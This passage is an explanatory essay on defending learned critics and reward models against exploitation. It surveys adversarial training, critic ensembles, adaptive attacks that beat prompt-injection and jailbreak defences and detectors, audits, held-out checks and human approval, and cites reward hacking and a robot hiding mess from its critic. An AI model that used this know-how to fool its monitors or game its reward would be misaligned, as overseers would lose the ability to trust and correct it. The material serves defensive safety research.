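Researchers can't easily list the permitted changes to a text, so they have used people or other models as attackers. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors then searched for injuries that it missed, and the researchers retrained it on what they found. This roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find another failure, from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool that suggested changes. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. The researchers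 could also set it to reject anything even slightly doubtful without much loss of quality in the remaining stories. Doubling an attacker's time would discourage some people, but an automated search could compensate by running twice as long.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor and unusual answers that a reward model scored highly. This worked even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding these answers to the training data made reward models harder to exploit and later training more stable. The method can only correct weaknesses that the attacking model finds, and an actor trained for longer may find others.

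### Several critics instead of one

A developer can also train several critics and trust their score only where they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a setting like Gao's. The combined score was either the lowest score from any critic or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-*n* sampling, this practically eliminated the fall in gold scores and improved final performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

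The benefit of using several critics depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose five critics each wrongly pass one picture in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all five would pass the same bad picture once in 10¹⁵ pictures. If they share a tenth of their errors, the rate is at least one in 10,000. Critics trained on the same data tend to share many errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar mistakes. Training also rewards an actor for answers that fool all the critics at once, so it can learn to produce them.

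### Why a defence has to face an attacker who knows it

Weak tests can make a defence look more effective than it is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended image models and found that earlier tests had often overestimated their accuracy by more than ten percentage points, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing. On RobustBench, four of the defended models correctly classify less than 2% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Another scored 71.28% under the standard attack but 64.20% when researchers also used attacks computed on the model it was based on.

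*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop models from following instructions planted in documents. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

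In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed inputs, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to propose better ones. An actor trains against a critic in the same way, so the results are relevant even when nobody is attacking.

Defences trained on a fixed set of attacks failed badly. Attacks in a standard test succeeded against one of them, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from image classifiers, which have become meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks as it went, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. A critic retrained on past exploits may therefore resist those and still fail against new ones.

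They also attacked four detectors, which are learned classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Their search had access to the detector's confidence, just as an actor has access to its critic's score. It got past three detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

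Keeping a defence secret helped somewhat. MELON runs a model a second time with a hidden request and compares its actions across the two runs. It stopped few attacks either way, but 76% of those that used no knowledge of how it worked succeeded, compared with 95% of those that did. People were more successful than automated attacks. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every case.

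These rates are for attackers with plenty of computing power, since Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. They don't show how often an outsider with a few attempts would succeed.

### Checks around the critic

If outsiders can query a critic, its owner can limit how many queries each user makes. A standard gradient-guided attack on language models makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps), so a limit of 100 per user would stop it unless the attacker could practise on a copy. The limit does less against skilled people, who may need only a few attempts. It is of little use against an actor in training, which needs a score for every attempt to learn. The nearest equivalent to a query limit during training is to stop early.

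Audits can catch an exploit that the critic misses, as long as the auditors choose outputs at random or pick the highest-scoring ones. If they check only outputs that the critic rates poorly, they will never see an exploit, because exploits score well. The auditors also need better information than the critic has, which they could get, for example, by visiting the room instead of looking at the photograph again.

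If the robot covers the mess in 5% of rooms, an audit of 60 random rooms has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it covers the mess in one room in 10,000, the audit needs about 30,000 rooms for the same chance. Audits are therefore well suited to training, which tends to turn a successful exploit into a habit, but poorly suited to a planner that needs to use an exploit only once.

Developers can also use a second critic whose score the actor never receives, so that training does not directly favour outputs that fool that critic. This protection weakens whenever developers act on the results. If a badly behaved model has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck, and developers discard every failed model and train another, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such models will pass. Developers could reserve a further check for the final decision, but they can rely on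 it fully only once.

Finally, a person can approve decisions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. A tidying robot might put clothes away without asking but need permission to throw anything out. A simple rule like this should determine which decisions need approval, because a learned classifier could be exploited too. If 1% of the robot's 1,000 daily decisions need approval, its owner has ten to consider. Human approval helps only if the person can tell a good decision from a bad one. It would have been little protection against flattery, which many users apparently liked.

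### Which measure suits which source of pressure

Outside attackers, training and planning exploit a critic in different ways, so a measure that works against one may have no effect on another. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measured effects.

| Measure | Outside attackers | Training | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | No effect | Useful if people can tell when quality peaks | Useful as a limit on how many plans the system compares |
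| KL penalty or quantilizer | No effect | Useful, but can prevent real improvement | Useful if the base distribution contains few exploits |
| Conservative critic | Little effect | Strong when the actor learns from fixed records | Useful, but also rules out good unfamiliar plans |
| Fresh judgements | Useful once people recognise the trick | Strong while people can keep up and aren't fooled | Too late if one bad plan does lasting harm |
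| Adversarial training | Partial, and only for the kinds of attack used | Partial; the actor may find new exploits | Partial; plans aren't limited to small changes |
| Several critics | Partial; many attacks fool more than one model | Useful, but shared errors remain | Useful, but shared errors remain |
| Query limits | Strong against automated searches, weaker against experts | Impractical, since learning needs scores | Same as comparing fewer plans |
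| Random audits | Useful against frequent attacks | Strong against habits, weak against rare exploits | Weak against an exploit used once |
| Separate check that gives no reward | Useful if attackers get no feedback from it | Strong until developers select models by its results | Useful if the planner can't predict its verdict |
| Human approval of high-stakes decisions | Strong if the person has independent information | Limits the harm from bad habits | Strong if the person can understand the plan |
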